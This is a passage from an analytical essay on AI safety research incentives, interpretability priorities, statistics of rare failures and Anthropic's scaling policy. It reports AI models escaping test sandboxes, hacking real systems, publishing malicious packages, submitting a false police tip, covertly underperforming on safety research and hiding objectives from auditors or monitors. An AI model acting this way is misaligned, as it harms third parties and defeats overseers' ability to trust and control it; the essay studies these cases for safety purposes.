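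Universities published about 53 papers on misinformation and the companies published 8, after adjusting for how many authors came from each. The numbers were almost equal for factual and coding errors, at 28 and 24, even though the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. Customers notice when a model invents facts, and companies lose business over it, but much of the harm from misinformation falls on people who aren't customers.

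Counting papers also misses a great deal of companies' work. Companies watch how people use their models and sometimes publish the results as reports instead of papers. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that several institutions published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with a steep fall at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. Their database even lacked the full version of OpenAI's best-known paper on human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. The count still measures how much outsiders can learn, and they could learn very little about the effects of released models.

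Strauss and colleagues accuse companies of choosing convenient safety work, and partly blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think leads companies to treat the model itself as the danger and overlook ordinary harms to users. Wentworth makes the same accusation, but thinks these companies avoid the core of the existential problem. A company that changed its work to satisfy either critique would probably still be open to the other.

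*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers the whole field, not only companies, and reports that interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Over the same period, work on attacking or constraining models, which includes robustness, defences and threat modelling, grew from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and agency are, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

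That last decline looks like an effect of Wentworth's selection. Like Alice, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the main centre for agent foundations, moved away from it because it doubted that the research would produce useful results in time. But some years in the count had fewer than 50 safety papers. If 2020 was one of them, 17.6% was at most nine papers, and nine papers would also be about 0.6% of 1,500. The number of papers on the subject may therefore have stayed about the same while the total grew. Theorists also often post on forums that such counts leave out.

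The number of papers on a topic can rise while the topic's share of research falls. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, 3.7 times as many as before, although interpretability's share of safety research had fallen since 2020.

### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

In December 2026 the team behind much of that early interpretability work announced that it had changed its priorities. For years its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts people can interpret and working out how those parts produce behaviour. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some new basic research on how models think (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

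The decision has several features of drift towards easy work. The time limit excludes projects like the one the team was founded to pursue. The new work gives quick feedback and supplies tools that the company needs to keep releasing models. A very similar team at Google DeepMind had already made the same move. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how that team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems it could attack directly. It chose them partly by its comparative advantage, meaning what it was already better placed than others to do, and measured progress by experiment. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recommended testable tasks that stand in for important safety problems in today's models, though these tasks have the same weaknesses as other proxies.

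The timing was also awkward, because the old aim had begun to look more achievable. Researchers had largely stopped studying single neurons, the basic units of a network, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who helped to establish that belief, now argues that it was mostly a mistake. In a preliminary audit of one open model, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron directions had one main function and only 2–4% remained unexplained. His 2023 project at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presents his argument as a working hypothesis.

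Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that it contributed two unrelated ideas at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Reading individual neurons is still far from enough to understand the network, since a single fact usually involves many neurons. Shone and Dunlap did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme and published it ten days before the team's announcement, so the company had not dropped the subject entirely.

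Lindsey's reasons for the change concern events rather than convenience, which supports calling it learning. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes will miss more. Claude and other models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. A complete account of a network had also proved difficult to produce. A team that ignored these developments to protect its original plan would be more like Merton's officials, who applied their rules in situations nobody had foreseen.

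The team also had a method that worked. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, in plain words. They trained a second copy to rebuild those numbers from the description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activations. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

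The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description could be fluent but misleading. The researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

On present evidence, this looks more like learning than drift. The team announced the change and gave reasons that outsiders can partly check, and the new tools address a danger that had become more pressing. The team could still drift later, though. If Cammarata is even partly right, a company that cares about long-term safety should put more people on full understanding, and an 18-month horizon gives its main team a continuing reason not to. It would help if the team said in advance which results would make it return to that work.

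### Cheaper work on problems with checkable answers

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could strengthen or weaken the preference for tractable problems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with results people can verify and how well it does on open-ended ones. Finding a prompt that gets past a filter is verifiable, because the prompt either works or doesn't, while deciding which dangers the filter should cover is open-ended.

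Suppose a checkable project and an open-ended one each used to take a researcher ten weeks, and AI cuts the checkable project to one week and the open-ended one to eight. Choosing the open-ended project now means giving up eight checkable projects instead of one, so a manager who compares lists of completed work will find that choice harder to justify.

Safety work can progress quickly when its results can be checked, as shown by the automated system that outdid human attackers on Anthropic's biological-weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of matching everyone in its bounty programme by January 2027. It called the task a research problem and had only "moderate confidence" of success, but it met the goal in October, almost three months early. The goal suited automation because the company had defined success as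 a comparison it could run.

Quick, easily checked projects may also free people for other work. A team with five such projects worth doing can finish them in five weeks and spend the rest of the year on harder questions. That depends on running out of quick projects, which seldom happens in security because attackers keep adapting and there is always another weakness to find. Managers would have to set aside the saved time for harder questions.

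An AI doing safety research may also not do its best. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as research on making models more capable. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and many of the tasks were unsavoury out of context, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse many of them.

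OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, but the company could measure it because the tasks came with items to grade and a matching set for comparison. A model asked to look for unforeseen dangers could do equally poor work, and its short list of findings would look like good news. Until researchers can detect this, they have a sound reason to give AI mainly the safety work they can grade. How much of the remaining work gets done will depend on how much time people have left for it.

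## Why rare disasters give little warning, and substitutes for that feedback

A researcher who attacks a filter learns within hours whether the attack worked, but a company may wait many years to learn whether its whole programme prevents catastrophes. Until then, every month without a catastrophe looks like success.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose each release of a model has the same chance p of leading to a serious failure, and one release has no effect on another. The chance that n releases all go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record lets a researcher rule out any value of p that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the solution of:

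(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n above about 30, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read about an operation with no reported complications, or had not yet had a disaster themselves.

After 30 releases without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on the disaster rate is about 3/30, or 10% per release. The true rate may be far lower, but a company cannot establish that from this record alone. It would need about 3,000 releases without a disaster to bring the limit down to one in a thousand.

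A clean record is even less useful for detecting drift. If the risk of failure per release rises from 1% to 5%, a company still has a 60% chance of getting through its next ten releases without a failure (0.95¹⁰), compared with 90% at the old level of risk.

Even these limits are too optimistic for AI. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, restricts the rule to independent events with a constant probability. New models are more capable than old ones and attackers learn, so the probability changes. A company also tests successive models with many of the same methods, so a flaw those methods miss can be present in every release. In the extreme case, one shared flaw determines the outcome of all 30 releases, so they count as one clean trial, for which the limit is 95%.

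Someone may also misuse a model a year after its launch, and the company may not notice. Anthropic overlooked the missing biological-weapons filters in its first risk report, in February 2026. According to The Next Web, the report did not include the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. After finding the gap, Anthropic wrote that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

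### Small savings that use up the safety margin

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained how an organisation can move closer to an accident while everyone does their normal work. He described work as moving within three limits, past which the firm goes bankrupt, the staff have more work than they can bear, or the work is no longer safe. Managers ask for efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work towards the safety limit.

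People vary their methods as conditions change, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. They keep the variations that save time or money, so the work drifts in one direction even though nobody chose it.

Extra layers of protection can hide this drift. When a system has several defences, breaking one has no visible effect because the others still hold. An AI company might protect a test by cutting it off from the internet, monitoring the model's actions and having a person read the logs. If an engineer turns off the monitor because it slows the tests, nothing happens. A second team, believing the monitor is still running, may then relax the internet restrictions. Each change would have been fairly safe by itself.

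Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Different parts of the shipping business had added equipment, accepted excess cargo and passengers, moved the ship to another route and put its crew under time pressure. An investigator could connect these decisions afterwards, but each department had seen only its own.

Some common remedies also look weak under this model. If a company widens its safety margin, people may adapt and use up the extra room. A safety campaign counteracts the drift towards unsafe work, but only while it lasts. Rasmussen thought it more promising to find the limit of safe operation, show it to the people doing the work and let them practise near it.

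He based the argument on inquiries into major accidents, including those at Bhopal and Chernobyl. His account of how they happened is plausible, but his diagram has no scale, so a manager cannot use it to work out how much margin is left.

### Challenger and the trouble with hindsight

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in a booster rocket. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years reconstructing the decisions behind the launch for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

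Engineers had designed the joint so that gas would never damage the O-rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it did. They investigated, concluded that the seal had enough material to spare and continued flying. They then came to expect damage. When later flights had worse damage, engineers compared it with what they had already accepted and found reasons to accept the worse damage too. In 1985 gas burned through one primary seal and damaged the backup. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She found that people had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that each decision had seemed reasonable in light of the one before.

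The night before the launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather. Their data were incomplete, and managers reversed the recommendation.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official commission, objected to NASA's reasoning about the damage. Gas had once eroded an O-ring a third of the way through, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. But the design allowed for no erosion, so Feynman thought any erosion was a sign that engineers did not understand the joint. He found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100. The 24 successful flights before the disaster could rule out only loss rates above about 12%. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

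Kroll and colleagues conclude from cases like this that the hazards behind disasters were usually well known beforehand, and that social and economic pressures kept people from acting on them. The main criticism of such conclusions is that hindsight makes drift look obvious. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who were told how a historical event turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely than people who weren't told. An investigator who knows which part failed can trace every compromise that led to the failure. But the shuttle had hundreds of other parts whose failure could have destroyed it, and engineers worried about many of them.

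Studying only disasters also hides how common the same behaviour is in organisations that avoid them. Suppose that 90% of organisations heading for a disaster have accepted a series of anomalies, but so have 80% of the others. If 1% of all organisations are heading for a disaster, finding such a series in an organisation raises the chance that it is one of them from 1% to only about 1.1%. These numbers are invented because nobody has good ones. Rasmussen noted that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, so after any accident it is easy to find someone who broke one.

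Vaughan partly answers this criticism, because she worked from documents of the time and tried to explain why the decisions made sense to the people who made them. Her study is good evidence of how a standard can slip, but it cannot show how often slipping leads to disaster. If an AI company moves a limit after an anomaly appears, that change is a more useful warning than the anomaly itself. Outsiders can check for such a change if the company recorded the limit beforehand.

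### Counting smaller failures

Rasmussen wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel". If disasters are too rare to serve as measurements, an organisation needs to measure something that happens more often and has similar causes.

The oil industry created such a measure after the explosion at Texas City, where a low injury rate had led to false confidence about safety. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published API RP 754, a standard that sorts events into four tiers.

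| Tier | What the company counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes of material with serious consequences | A large release, or a fire that injures workers |
| 2 | Escapes with smaller consequences | A leak above a lower threshold |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | A pressure-relief valve has to open |
| 4 | Lapses in the work that maintains defences | An overdue inspection |

Companies publish figures for the top two tiers and mainly use Tiers 3 and 4 internally. These lower tiers contain leading indicators, which managers can use to spot weakening defences before an accident happens. In an AI company, a monitor stopping a model from leaving its test environment would belong in Tier 3, and an overdue review of the monitor's alerts would belong in Tier 4.

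American refiners have reported a falling rate of Tier 1 events, which is encouraging but hard to interpret. In 2016 a new edition of the standard raised the damage threshold for a Tier 1 fire from $25,000 to $100,000, so some events dropped a tier without becoming less dangerous. Counts at a single site are also unreliable, because a plant that averages two serious events a year will have none in about one year in seven by chance.

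The lower tiers produce more data but are easier to manipulate. A plant can reduce its Tier 3 count by widening the range it considers safe for a tank, and its Tier 4 count by moving the due date of an inspection. Staff can also stop reporting events, which improves the figures even as the plant becomes less safe. A sudden fall in Tier 3 events with no change in equipment or methods should therefore worry a manager at least as much as a rise.

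### Reports from people who nearly had an accident

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

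The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report such events. But pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976. It removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that the pilot reports within ten days, unless they involve a crime or an accident.

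The system has received around two million reports. In an early analysis of 28,000 of them, the NASA researchers Billings and Cheaney found that more than 70% involved a problem passing on information. Accident investigations alone could not have supplied so many cases.

The number of reports does not measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them. A pilot may file one mainly to avoid a penalty, and publicity can double the reports of a hazard that has not changed. If an airline rewarded low or high numbers, staff would withhold reports or file trivial ones to meet the target.

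Collecting warnings also achieves little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators later found that records from the previous three years or so contained more than 15,000 cases of helicopters and airliners passing near each other there. In 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. So many encounters that close at one airport are hard to dismiss as chance, although the pattern is easier to see in hindsight.

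### Hiding a fault to see who finds it

An organisation can also stage failures to test whether its staff catch them. A 2015 leak revealed that undercover government testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Passengers had been flying safely all that time, which gave no sign that the screening was failing.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an AI version of this test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide this aim. The model learned from invented documents that reward models had odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate. It then wrote answers to exploit these biases, including some that it had only read about and had never been trained to exploit.

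Four teams of researchers had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the trainers had done. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal numbers and its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read the answers, failed. The exercise therefore tested the value of access as well as skill, though four teams and one model are a small sample.

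Planting faults lets a company estimate how many real ones its reviewers have missed, which it can't do by waiting for a disaster. If reviewers find 18 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is 90%. If they also find 9 real faults, there were probably about 10, and one remains. But this assumes that reviewers are as likely to find a real fault as a planted one. If they are only half as likely, the 9 are 45% of a total of 20, and 11 remain. In the Anthropic exercise, the trainers had left documents about the model's aim in the training data. An aim that arose by accident might leave no such evidence.

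A company that wants a good score can plant easy faults, reuse old ones or tell the searchers what to expect. In 2006 an official at the American airport security agency emailed airports to warn them of a possible covert test and describe the testers. The safest arrangement is for people who do not answer to the searchers' managers to choose the faults and keep them secret.

### AI agents on real websites in 2026

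AI companies had many near misses in 2026, and they found some of them very late. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and that the search found three incidents. Unlike the warning about the Virginia mountain, this one reached a competitor within weeks.

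But the search missed some runs. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident from January. All four had happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. If anyone had noticed the fourth incident in January, Anthropic could have checked the partner's exercises before giving them to later models. One of those models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

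Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the four known incidents again but no others as serious. The known incidents in effect served as planted faults to test the search. Finding all four is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

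The incidents were far from independent trials, since four of the seven runs were repeats of one exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. The rate also depended heavily on the setting. In a test where the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests.

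In July, Anthropic first said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger hints that the targets were real, and its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed. The early disclosure was partly wrong, but it let outsiders begin checking their own systems six weeks sooner.

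Anthropic had reported milder forms of both problems, biased reasoning and recklessness, in earlier system cards, much as engineers had seen O-ring damage before. The resemblance is only partial, because nothing in the published record shows that Anthropic relaxed a limit to accommodate the behaviour, and many oddities described in system cards never lead to an incident. Anthropic's pre-release tests had also given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether a hacking exercise was real.

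In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe behaviour on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Claude models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required payment or a token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal effects.

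On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web form while making up and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model's instructions forbade purchases, new accounts and anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective wasted time on it. The police still called the delay unacceptable, which was reasonable because the spam filter was not Anthropic's safeguard.

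OpenAI was also slow to disclose incidents. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki forum, which the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month, OpenAI published six cases, the first under a new disclosure framework. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that it was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Four more cases followed in October. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI rated two of them as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months afterwards.

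Like NASA's count of pilot reports, a count of published cases is a poor measure of the failure rate, and a company that published nothing would appear safer. It would be more informative to measure how long a company takes to discover an event, and how long it then takes to tell the people affected. Both delays should shrink if the new procedures work, though a company could make the second look shorter by declaring the discovery late.

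Some of Anthropic's changes deal with the hazard directly. It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations and set requirements for partners who run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. But tests without internet access are less like real use. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

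Anthropic also tried its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate set, which checks models' written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as having no real stakes. Anthropic says it will keep internet access off until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic would have to plant about 300 varied examples and catch every one to show with 95% confidence that the monitors miss fewer than 1% of these actions.

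## How public commitments steer effort and put pressure on risk findings

A company that writes down in advance what it will do if a test goes badly leaves itself less room to explain the result away. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and by July 2026 it had published nine versions. The policy's effect on people's work is more fully documented than that of any other public promise by an AI company, and the record includes an insider's account of the pressure on those who had to judge whether a model had become dangerous.

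### Safeguards first, or a pause

The first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. A model with more dangerous abilities needed a higher level. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it was about to build such a model before the safeguards were ready. In October 2024 Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

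Anthropic's promise allowed for exceptions from the start. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version added a broader exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards on the grounds that this would add little risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

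Anthropic also made smaller changes to the rule, listed in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it stopped prescribing particular tests and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level one level ahead. In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. That month it also activated ASL-3 for the first time, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make biological or chemical weapons.

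Anthropic argued for leaving out insiders because large numbers of people getting round the filters posed a greater threat than theft by one of a few capable employees. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, since a company about to fail its own security standard would have wanted the same change.

### What the 2026 rewrite removed, kept and added

Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed the pause and the series of increasingly high levels. It made security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of risks without explanation.

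Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the channel through which staff can report violations. It added the regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a new risk category for sabotage by the models themselves, and some promises that depend on what rivals do. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out in their GovAI assessment that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

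Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this was getting harder to establish, and two weeks later it dropped the threshold. The timing looks bad, but crossing the threshold would mainly have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. It had already done much of that work in a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, published on the same day as the announcement.

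### Karnofsky's account from inside

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the drafting of version 3.0 of its policy. In a personal explanation published when that version appeared, he wrote that he had wanted a public standard that a company would work hard to meet because falling short would be embarrassing. He said a voluntary pause by one company was never a main aim.

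He thinks this partly succeeded with jailbreaks. Researchers prioritised the biological-weapons classifiers largely because the policy demanded them. For the company to use them well, engineers then had to fit them into production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partners that sold access to the models to run the same filters. Many of these people had more urgent work and their own opinions about what was dangerous. But because the goal was public and senior managers backed it, anyone who wanted to weaken the filters met resistance. Staff would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update of the published safety report.

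The eleven-month gap in the filters on contractors' conversations suggests that this pressure did not reach every part of the company. Karnofsky also doubts whether strong resistance to jailbreaks on a few subjects was worth more than moderate resistance on many.

Karnofsky has a more mixed view of the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to expand its security work, but much of the effort went into a few prominent measures, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow a thief trying to copy a model's weights. Karnofsky considers this limit a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected dull improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it covered skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, while others had a lower bar in mind,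 which Karnofsky thinks the company probably met even without the new limit. The focus on prominent measures resembles the effect Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted for bonuses, with a public standard in place of money.

The next safety levels caused more trouble, because people generally understood them to require protection against attackers working for governments. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that its models would cross the corresponding thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then except by stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Staff lost the urgency they had felt in the earlier work. They could try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

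A finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would have badly damaged Anthropic. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

His account is therefore evidence of pressure, not of false findings. He helped design both the old system and its replacement, and had argued for the change for a year, so he had an interest in describing the old one as harmful. But he takes some of the blame himself, and admitting that commercial consequences weighed on risk assessments reflects badly on his employer. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, made a similar complaint about the original approach in remarks that Mowshowitz collected.

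### Two ways to avoid a costly pause

The same rule could help with jailbreaks and do harm later, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a pause would cost a company 100. If the company can build the missing safeguard for 20, building it is the cheapest way to avoid the pause, so the rule encourages the company to build it. If the safeguard would cost 300, or nobody knows how to build it, the company can avoid the pause only by concluding that its model has not crossed the threshold.

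The cost also affects how much evidence the company will want. Let C be what it loses by declaring that a model has crossed, H what it would lose by failing to declare a real crossing, and p the probability that the model has crossed. A company that considered only its own losses would make the declaration when:

p × H > C, or p > C/H

If H is 200 and C, the cost of a declaration, is 10, a 5% probability is enough to justify declaring. If C is 100, the company will wait for 50%, and if C is 200 or more, no probability is high enough. H is lower for the company than for society because most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders. The company will therefore tend to demand too much evidence even when C is modest.

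People don't have to make this calculation consciously. The effect is the same if they ask for one more test whenever a result is alarming and accept it when it is reassuring. Such habits matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, and it can stay ambiguous for a long time. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial.

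Lowering C makes an honest finding easier, but it also weakens the incentive to invest in safeguards. A company that faces a penalty of 10 will not spend 20 on a safeguard to avoid it. This resembles Wijen's trade-off, in which stricter rules increase compliance but fit the problem less well. Here, though, a strict rule can also corrupt the information people need to apply it.

Karnofsky accepts that the new incentives might be weaker, but hopes that embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews will be enough. He also hopes that staff will work harder towards a goal they can reach than towards one they find hopeless. He prefers goals that are ambitious, achievable and likely to remain worthwhile if circumstances change. These criteria are sensible for planning a year's work but less reassuring for setting safety standards, because the protection that a dangerous model needs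 may not be achievable in time.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Critics describe the same events as a company abandoning a promise once it became hard to keep. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. They said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers, which was one of the cases Karnofsky later found unworkable. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had publicly told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that it stated the conditions, not that they would never change.

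Mowshowitz rejects this defence, arguing that Anthropic benefited from the stronger impression and knew or should have known that people were relying on it. Thomas largely conceded the point about tone. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic and many of its employees, himself included, had presented the commitments as more ironclad than made sense, which he called poor judgement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, accused the company of using the commitments to recruit staff who cared about safety and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones.

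The rule had not required a pause by February 2026, so Anthropic did not drop it to avoid a pause that was already required. But by Karnofsky's own account, the rule was distorting daily work before it formally applied, and the company expected to reach the thresholds soon. Karnofsky says he proposed the change in February 2025 because the design was flawed, which may well be true. Outsiders who wanted a promise that would hold under commercial pressure would see the flaw as the rule putting the company under that pressure.

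Several critics nevertheless thought Anthropic was right to drop the rule. Habryka called the old policy obviously unworkable, and Mowshowitz preferred an open change to a quiet one just before a release. But they wanted Anthropic to face consequences for having made the promise. Mowshowitz observed that public anger had always been what enforced the policy, whereas Karnofsky treated such anger as a sign that people had read the policy too rigidly. If a company can revise its promises with few consequences, outsiders should put less weight on the next ones.

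Williams and Freund of GovAI began with a negative view of Anthropic's revised policy and ended with a mildly positive one. They largely accept Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally. If Anthropic had kept the pause rule and used its exit clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund were less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment because they had never thought a pause likely. But they worry that a report admitting high risk while defending a release would get far less attention than a pause, which would have been a credible alarm. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks and might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Williams and Freund also suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which it has not done in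 the policy.

### What the Roadmap's goals measure

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) sets dated goals and grades itself on them in public. By October 2026 it had closed five of its original goals.

| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Moonshot" security research | 1 April 2026 | Choose one to three projects and start them | Counted as met on 2 April |
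| Rules for keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finish an internal report, then set a new goal or decline to | Report finished on 29 March |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Publish them | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Checks that training fits Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Review training data and model behaviour systematically | Partly done, retired on 19 October |
| Internal attacks on its own filters | 1 January 2027 | Match the outsiders in its bounty programme | Met on 6 October |

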